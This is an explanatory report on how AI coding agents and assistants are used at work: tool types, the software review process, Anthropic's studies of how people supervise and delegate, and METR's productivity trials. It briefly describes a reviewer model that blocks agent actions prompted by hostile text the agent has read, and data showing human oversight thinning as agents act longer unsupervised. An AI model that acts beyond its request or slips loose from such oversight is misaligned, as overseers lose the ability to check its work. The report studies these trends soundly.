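# AI Coding Agents and Chat Assistants in Professional Work: Speed, Quality and Human Understanding

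## The tools, and how a piece of work moves from request to release

AI tools for professional work write code or text on request. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software development was one of the first fields to adopt these tools. JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of developers used AI coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Office workers in other fields have begun to use AI tools too.

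The tools differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result. A developer may accept one suggested line or receive a finished change to dozens of files. In both cases, somebody has to approve the work and take responsibility for it. Much of the debate over these tools is about whether that person still examines and understands what they approve.

### Four kinds of tool

With autocomplete, a model suggests the next lines of code while the developer types either code or a plain-language comment on what the code should do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the first widely adopted tool of this kind, GitHub Copilot, to June 2022. (GitHub is the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store their code and work on it together.) The developer accepts each suggestion, edits it or keeps typing, and so approves the model's code a few lines at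 a time.

With a chat assistant, the user types a question or an instruction, perhaps pasting in a paragraph or an error message, and the model replies with an explanation, a draft or a block of code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made this form familiar. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in a product glossary that such assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself". The user can read the answer before copying it, but doesn't have to. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, an AI-based code editor, brought chat into the editor, so that the model could read a project's files directly.

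An interactive agent reads, edits and runs files while the user watches and steers. Tools of this kind arrived in early 2025. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes what may happen when a user types a task such as "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code, and runs the tests again. Each result helps the model choose the next step. The user can stop the agent with a key press, or type a correction that the agent takes up before its next step. A turn is one message and everything the agent does in response. A session is one continuous run of messages and actions between a person and a model, and usually contains many turns.

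Claude Code used to ask by default before every file edit and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In current versions, terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or organization has chosen otherwise. A second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Users can still choose a manual mode that stops for most edits and commands, or a plan mode in which the agent changes no source files until the user accepts its plan. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The change affects how to read older studies, because people who used an interactive agent in 2025 may have approved each step, while users of the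 same product now may look closely only at the end.

An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone and returns a finished change for review. OpenAI launched its cloud-based agent on 16 May 2025 (*Introducing Codex*, 2025), and GitHub released one for Copilot three days later. The user describes a task in writing or assigns the agent an existing item from the project's task list. The agent then plans the work, edits the code and runs the tests on a temporary machine in the cloud. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is limited to one code project and one proposed set of changes, and each session to 59 minutes. Because the work doesn't run on the developer's own computer, one person can use several agents at once.

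Researchers divide these tools in different ways. Demirer and colleagues call interactive tools "sync agents" and autonomous ones "async agents." *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (2026) groups all assistants inside the code editor together and compares them with autonomous agents. Some products can also work both interactively and autonomously. Codex and Claude Code can each go through a small fix step by step with the user, or take away a large task and return the whole change, so readers can't tell from a product's name alone how closely anyone supervised the work.

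Claude Code was the most widely used tool in the JetBrains survey, with 39% of developers using it at work, compared with 21% for Copilot, 16% for Codex and 12% for Cursor. Claude Code's share had risen from 18% in January 2026, and Codex's from 3%. JetBrains sells its own AI tools, which about 9% of developers used.

### A software change, from issue to release

Suppose a payroll program's export leaves out the last employee on the list. A customer complains, and somebody on the team writes an issue, an entry in the project's task list that describes the problem. The team agrees on what the program should do and assigns the issue to a developer.

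The code lives in a repository, which stores the project's files and their history. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where her changes don't affect the main code. She finds the faulty instruction, corrects it, and adds a small test that exports five employees and counts five rows. Then she saves the work as a commit, a reversible bundle of code changes with a short description, in this case "include last row in export". GitHub recommends that each commit hold one complete change, so the team can later undo it without losing anything else.

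Next she opens a pull request, which submits her changes for review before they join the main code. It includes a summary and a link to the issue. Automated checks run the project's tests. A colleague reads the changed lines and asks what happens when the list is empty, so she adds a second commit to handle that case. Once the colleague approves the pull request, she merges the fix into the main code. Some repositories block any merge that lacks an approving review.

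At this point the customer still has the old program. The fix reaches customers with the next release, a packaged version of the software that the team makes available to users. According to GitHub's *About releases*, the package usually comes with notes on its contents and links to the files. A release may contain one merged pull request or hundreds.

The kinds of tool differ in how far they take a piece of work from request to release. The table adapts Demirer and colleagues' scheme, which does not include chat assistants.

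| Stage | Autocomplete | Chat assistant | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Suggests lines | Supplies code to paste in | Edits files while the developer watches | Edits files alone |
| Commit | No role | Can word the description | Helps the developer prepare it | Makes it |
| Pull request | No role | Can word the summary | Helps the developer prepare it | Opens it |

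In their terms, autocomplete "augments" developers by making their own effort go further. Agents "partially automate" a stage when they produce its output and a person then has to review it. The difference matters because the tools' effects differ by stage. Real products do not fit the scheme exactly. Claude Code, for instance, will make the commit itself if the user asks.

AI is also used in the review stage, which the scheme leaves mostly to people. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, Claude reviews and corrects most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look, according to a post by Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The human reviewer then starts with code in which many routine mistakes have already been fixed.

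The developer could instead assign the export bug to Copilot, an autonomous agent, much as she would to a colleague. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent marks the issue with an eyes emoji, creates a branch, and opens a draft pull request straight away. It adds commits and status messages as it works. GitHub explains that the agent requests a review from her when it has finished. Ordinarily, both the person who wrote a change and the person who reviewed it have been through it before the merge, but here the developer has written no code, so the reviewer may be the first and possibly the only person to read it.

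Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents on public GitHub, sampled 1,990 recent pull requests in its December edition and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. This count misses agents that leave no public mark. It also covers only public projects, so it gives little idea of agent use inside companies.

### A report, from draft to signature

A report goes through similar stages, usually with fewer tools to manage them. Suppose a client asks an engineering firm about flood risk at a building site. A junior engineer drafts the report, a colleague edits it, someone checks the figures against the rainfall records, and a senior engineer signs it. The signature combines approval, merge and release, because the client relies on the text from then on.

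A chat assistant can turn the junior engineer's notes into a draft, or shorten and reword it during editing. An interactive agent can open the folder of rainfall records, calculate the tables and write the document into a file. An autonomous agent can take the client's brief and return a complete report. This last use is new to most offices but growing. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers other than developers at about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users in June. They mainly used it to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. The following month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office tasks, as Dong Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

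Checking written work is harder to automate than checking code. The payroll test passes or fails, and an agent can run it as often as necessary. There is no such test for the sentence "the site floods about once in fifty years", so somebody has to go back to the records and the method behind the estimate. Many offices also have no formal equivalent of the pull request, which records who changed what and who approved it, but they could adopt one. GitHub uses the same process of branches and review for its site policies and documentation as it does for code.

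### Time, output, quality and understanding

Claims about AI and productivity can refer to at least four different things: how long a task takes, how much a person produces, how good the product is, and what the person responsible for it understands. One can improve while another stays the same or gets worse.

The speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI, and its size depends on when the measurement ends. An agent might cut the developer's time on the payroll fix from an hour to ten minutes but give a colleague half an hour of extra reading. A measurement that ends when the code is ready would leave out that half hour.

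Output is easier to count, in commits, pull requests or pages, but counting gives a trivial change the same weight as an important one. The value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with AI, whatever tasks they choose. It can differ considerably from the speed gain because people take on different work when they have a new tool. For example, GitHub suggests giving its agent the "nice to have" improvements that otherwise sit untouched on a team's list. Completing a task that nobody would have started saves no time, but the result may be worth having or worth very little.

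The quality of software includes whether it works, whether it is secure, and how easily the next developer can change it. The quality of a report includes accuracy and clarity. Understanding is how well a person knows the work. The developer who approved the export fix understands it if she can explain why the last row disappeared and could repair the code if it failed again. A correct fix can be approved when nobody understands it, and a developer can know every line of a clumsy program because she wrote it.

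Reviewer engagement is how far a person examines, questions and understands output before approving it. It is difficult to observe because an approval looks the same after an hour's study as after a glance. The figures that companies can easily get are of limited use for measuring it. GitHub, for example, gives its business customers counts of the pull requests its agent has created and merged, along with the median time to merge. A fall in time to merge could mean clearer code or less careful reading.

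The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in an essay that the slower process, in which developers had to read a colleague's code and ask questions before changing it, was partly waste but also gave a team a shared understanding of its system. If he is right, a team could lose that understanding even while each member finishes tasks sooner and the software works. His argument is based on experience rather than measurement.

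### Two study designs

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI. The groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, so a difference in results too large to be plausibly due to chance is evidence of the tool's effect. The result applies most directly to the people, tasks and tool versions in the trial, which can be a serious limitation when the tools change every few months.

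A difference-in-differences study compares the change among people who adopted a tool with the change among people who did not. If adopters go from 10 commits a week to 20 while the others go from 10 to 14, the estimated effect is 6 commits a week. Such studies can follow very large numbers of people in their ordinary work, but the estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can observe directly.

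Demirer and colleagues tried to make the assumption more believable in their study of activity records for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy with a new project, and many apparent non-adopters may be using AI privately. They therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, whose activity was similar on the matching date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI to see whether the method would produce an effect where none should exist.

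## How professionals divide a session between themselves and the AI

In a typical session with an interactive agent, the person makes most decisions about what to do, and the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of this division of labor, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes automated use, where a program usually sends the instructions.

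### Planning and execution

A Claude model analyzed each session, and no researcher read individual transcripts. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run). It credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

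In the payroll example, the developer would decide that the export must include the last employee, and perhaps that a test should confirm it. Claude would find the bug and choose the fix. By this measure she keeps control of the task, but she may have little idea how the fix works.

A typical session had about four turns. Claude responded to each user message with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output on average. A four-turn session would therefore give the user nearly 10,000 words to read. Claude took the most actions per message, about 16, when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

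Writing, fixing and testing code and running other agents made up only 56% of sessions. In another 17%, people operated software, for instance by deploying or monitoring it. Planning and exploring took 14%, and analysis or prose 13%. Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%.

Outside researchers found a similar division in a broader set of conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage. One of them, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, examined roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. More than half of the conversations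 involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People varied in how well they understood what Claude produced. The lab was free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but like Anthropic's own researchers, it relied on Claude's reading of conversations that nobody on the team could open.

### What expertise adds

In the 400,000-session study, Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating reflects knowledge of the task, not the person's job. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at month-end, while a senior engineer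 asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

Experts got more work out of each instruction. A novice's message typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in their work and the models they used. Once Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more text.

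Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the other users. Users with a working knowledge of the subject therefore got most of the benefit of expertise.

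The difference between experts and novices was larger in relative terms when a session ran into trouble, such as when tests failed or the user objected to the output. Experts turned 15% of these sessions into verified successes, and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic points out that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

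Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject contributes more to a session's success than knowing how to code. The evidence points that way, but Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may look more expert only because their sessions went smoothly. The researchers also could not see whether anyone later used the code. And a user can confirm success after trying a program once, without reading any of its code.

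### Approving less and interrupting more

Users can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand, or by watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, in Claude Code data from late 2025 and early 2026, that users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without stopping for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

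Anthropic takes this as a sign that supervision has become more targeted. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let routine steps pass and intervene when something goes wrong. Consistent with this account, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The old approval prompts may have been a weak check anyway. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for the agent's permission requests. That rate could reflect careful users reviewing mostly sensible requests, or people clicking "yes" out of habit.

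The same data could also mean that users are supervising less. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Some interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes, including the 7% in which users had received enough help to continue alone. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one at the prompt, while those on auto-approval have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even while users object to fewer actions overall.

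Anthropic raises two other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in auto-approval may be people changing the setting to suit themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Apart from these explanations, the most experienced users were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start. The sample included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

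In data from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so supervision is likely to be loosest on some of the work hardest to check afterwards.

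The agent's questions make up for some of this. In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such questions give planning decisions back to the user, provided the agent recognizes which decisions are worth asking about.

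If experienced users have learned to aim their supervision better, rather than simply paying less attention, they should catch at least as large a share of the agent's errors as they did when they approved every step. To test this, researchers would need to record the errors in each session, including those nobody noticed, and when the user stepped in. They could plant known faults in the agent's work or trace later bug fixes back to the sessions that introduced the bugs. They would also have to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty and, ideally, assign the approval settings at random. Data on whether users opened the changed files and how long they spent there would also help. Counts of approvals and interruptions contain none of this information, and they will be even harder to interpret now that auto mode is the usual default.

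### How experienced developers steer an agent

Direct observation gives a better idea of what people do between interventions. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. All the participants had at least three years of professional experience.

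The title refers to vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what you want and trusting the code it writes without carefully reviewing it. *Coding With AI* (2025) distinguishes this from AI-assisted coding, where developers stay involved in design and implementation, and from agentic coding, where they delegate substantial tasks to agents. Vibe coding is a way of working rather than a kind of tool, so people can use the same interactive agent whether they vibe code or check every line.

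Most of the 13 developers began with a plan. The 11 who were doing more than debugging all controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The developers then gave the agent the work in small pieces, with a median of 1.8 steps per instruction across the group. Two plans ran to about 70 steps, but the developers who used them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. One developer, who was adding a way for users to score annotations from 1 to 4, set out separate steps for the data, the keyboard shortcuts and the display, then told the agent to do only the first.

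How the developers checked the results depended on what they already knew. Nine worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They followed the agent's decisions, tried out the program and treated the results with suspicion. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and another used a debugger to track down faulty code. The thirteenth developer wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing system. The title is right that these professionals kept control, but on unfamiliar tasks some of them, like vibe coders, accepted code they might not have read.

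The survey respondents drew fairly clear limits around what they would hand over. On average they said they had needed to change the agent's code about half the time. Huang and colleagues also counted how many people described particular kinds of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
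| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| High-level planning, such as system design | 13 | 23 |
| Finished code with no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and tasks needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These developers were probably more careful than most. People who are sharing their screen with researchers and explaining themselves aloud have good reason to check things. The survey went to GitHub users involved with AI projects, and only 6% answered, so it overrepresents enthusiasts with opinions about good practice. The developers were also using 2025 models, and developers may now give agents larger pieces of work. One respondent was already doing so because newer models could manage tasks that had needed breaking up a few months earlier.

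### Code in unfamiliar languages

The developers who did not read all the code may be part of a growing group, because agents make it easier to work in an unfamiliar programming language. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that named Claude as co-author. Using a form of difference-in-differences, they compared developers who adopted it between April and September 2025 with those who had not yet adopted it but would by January 2026.

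In the month of adoption, the average number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Of these additional languages, 1.2 were ones the developer had never used in the observed history, about four times the usual rate. The number of languages in use stayed above its pre-adoption level for months. Specialists who had worked in a narrow range of languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists.

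A commit by Claude both marks the adoption date and adds to the language count, so Quispe and Xu repeated the analysis without any commits that credited Claude. About two-thirds of the increase remained. They describe this remainder as the developer's unassisted work, but some of it may be AI-written code that the commits don't credit. A bigger problem is that a developer may install Claude Code because she has already decided to build something in Rust and doesn't know the language. In that case the project caused the adoption, and she might have found another way to build it without Claude Code. Quispe and Xu therefore present their results as associations.

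They also describe what has expanded as "a production frontier, not a skill frontier", meaning that a Python developer can deliver a Rust project by directing and checking an agent, whether or not she could write Rust alone. Their economic model assumes that the agent's output is worth nothing if the developer can't specify and verify it. The data show that developers published code in new languages, but not how they verified it. A developer who can't read Rust can still run the program and its tests, as the three developers in the fieldwork did, but she will find it much harder to notice a fault that no test covers.

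### Inside Anthropic

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, repeatedly reports concern about losing the ability to supervise the AI. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise, such as data dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs that nobody had found time for.

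More than half of respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That was the lowest of five bands, so it includes people who would delegate nothing. Respondents were estimating what they could delegate, not reporting what they did, and they had to decide for themselves what "fully" meant. Some took it to mean no checking at all, and others light oversight.

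In interviews, engineers said they preferred to delegate tasks that were dull, self-contained, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep high-level design for themselves. They delegated more as the models improved. The transcripts show a similar change. Between February and August 2025, the AI's longest run of uninterrupted actions in a session rose from an average of about 10 to 21, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

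Some engineers feared that their skills would fade as they delegated more. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well means supervising it, which requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior might make and only an experienced person would recognize as a problem. Some staff occasionally worked without Claude to stay sharp. Others were less worried, either because they expected to recover the skills if needed or because they doubted that hand-coding would ever return. The interviews don't show whether anyone's skills had declined.

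Anthropic's staff have reason to think well of a product their company sells, and their answers were not anonymous. About half the respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on internal message channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who replied. Anthropic acknowledges these weaknesses and doubts that the findings apply to other organizations. The 400,000-session study and the autonomy study draw on far more people, but they also come from Anthropic and cover only its models.

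Later figures from the company suggest that the human share has kept shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, questions how respondents understood the survey and argues that a third party should ideally run such surveys. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that in October the head of Anthropic's platform engineering team said Claude wrote all of her team's code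 while engineers handled design and verification. Agents there could already repair tests on their own, but managers were still cautious about letting them change the main codebase unsupervised.

Outside the company, users give more modest estimates of what AI could take over. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports the results of an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 33% thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% put the share at 60% to 90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job.

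As agents take on more, people have trouble keeping up with them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff increasingly built tools to monitor agents instead. The share of this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The same summary reports that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person.

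Anthropic regards human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026) observes in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the company never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. While an agent waits, its user may be reading the last result closely, sitting in a meeting or attending to five other agents, and waiting time alone can't show which.

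## Whether coding tasks take less time

The effect of AI on coding time has changed as the tools have changed. In the first randomized trials, developers with AI finished a set exercise sooner or completed more work than those without it. In early 2025, experienced developers working on their own projects took longer with AI. By early 2026 they were probably faster with it, but so many refused to work without AI that researchers could no longer measure the difference reliably.

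### Early trials of autocomplete and chat

Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 55.8% less time than those without it. The exercise suited Copilot because the developers could see the automated tests their server had to pass and the model had probably learned from a lot of similar code, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

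Cui and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, and less experienced developers gained most, according to the summary in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). If task size and working hours stayed the same, that would mean about 21% less time per task. But the researchers counted pull requests, and a developer can split the same work into more of them. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) also counted pull requests rather than measuring time. They found that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents such as Claude Code merged about 24% more pull requests.

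Quispe and Xu note that the early studies all tested autocomplete or chat tools. Their results therefore don't carry over directly to agents.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial to measure how long real work takes. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for about five years and made 1,500 commits each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

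Each developer listed real issues from their project and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, often as an interactive agent. When AI wasn't allowed, they couldn't use any generative AI.

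The developers recorded their screens, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how long all of this took. Because they had set the list of issues in advance, AI could not make them look more productive by encouraging longer code or smaller pull requests. The reported time included the developer's work after review but not the reviewer's time.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that.

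The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which issues would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. A developer completes each task only once, either with or without AI, and so never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

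### Why the developers were slower

To estimate where the time went, the researchers analyzed 84 hours of screen recordings, labeling what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

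Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew better.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
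- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things.

Critics often object that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still attributes part of the gap between perceived and actual speed to inexperience with AI. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to show reliably whether experience mattered.

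Some developers may also have accepted a slower pace because working with AI took less effort, and some may have used it to do a more thorough job. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the AI issues, but the evidence for both explanations was mixed.

One participant later described working through 19 of the issues on a million-line project that reproduces much of a web browser. The agent often broke the project's conventions, even though neighboring folders contained many examples, so the developer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the instructions. On repetitive tests, it sometimes got three or four right in a row before going badly wrong. One model kept adding a constant that the current web standard leaves out, even after the developer objected. The developer expected one batch of tests to take an hour, but it took more than four. They warned against reading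 much into single cases, because the estimates for issues without AI were often wrong too. For this developer, AI made the dull tasks more enjoyable, almost like a game, but probably no faster.

These developers worked to high standards, on projects where a colleague would usually review the result. They read the AI's code and threw much of it away. Part of the slowdown therefore came from the time they spent reviewing, and developers who accepted more of the code unread might have finished sooner. The participant saw more promise in giving several agents a task each and reviewing their work in turn, which the trial wasn't designed to measure.

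### The second METR trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the trial's results. They had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

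| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup in less than a year. But both of the new intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

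METR (2026) thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these figures, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI.

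Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four, or 34% overall. If she submits only the first six to a trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, unassisted work looks faster than it is.

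Developers also often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken them. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 30 of them on another issue, the task took either 10 minutes or 40, depending on whether she counts those 30. The first trial mostly avoided this problem because its developers usually watched the agent work.

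METR's argument that its figures are too low depends on developers having held back the tasks on which AI would actually have saved the most time, but the first trial showed that their judgment of AI could be poor. There is some evidence that their judgment had improved. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated an average speedup of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations therefore partly predicted where AI would help. The developer with the largest estimated speedup gained 25%, but the highest of 57 estimates is probably due partly to luck.

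METR is considering running shorter and better-paid experiments, giving every developer the same tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Each option has a drawback. For example, standardized tasks are less realistic, and even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to give up AI for all their work.

### Robot engineers in late 2026

Comparisons are easier to run where people don't yet depend on agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. The engineers had 7 to 14 years' experience with their simulation software, but only one used AI almost daily. On two days, eight weeks apart, they worked on six kinds of task from their normal jobs, using an agent for half of the tasks. On the second day they swapped which tasks they used the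 agent for, so that each engineer would try every kind of task both ways, but one engineer missed that day.

The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. On the first day, two engineers extended an existing program by hand in 38 and 42 minutes, while the two using the agent ran out of time at 60 minutes. Engineers with the agent did about as well as those without it only on a highly repetitive task, writing the movement routines between a set of positions. The company's head of robot programming also rated the solutions made with the agent lower on average, although he knew which solutions had been made with it.

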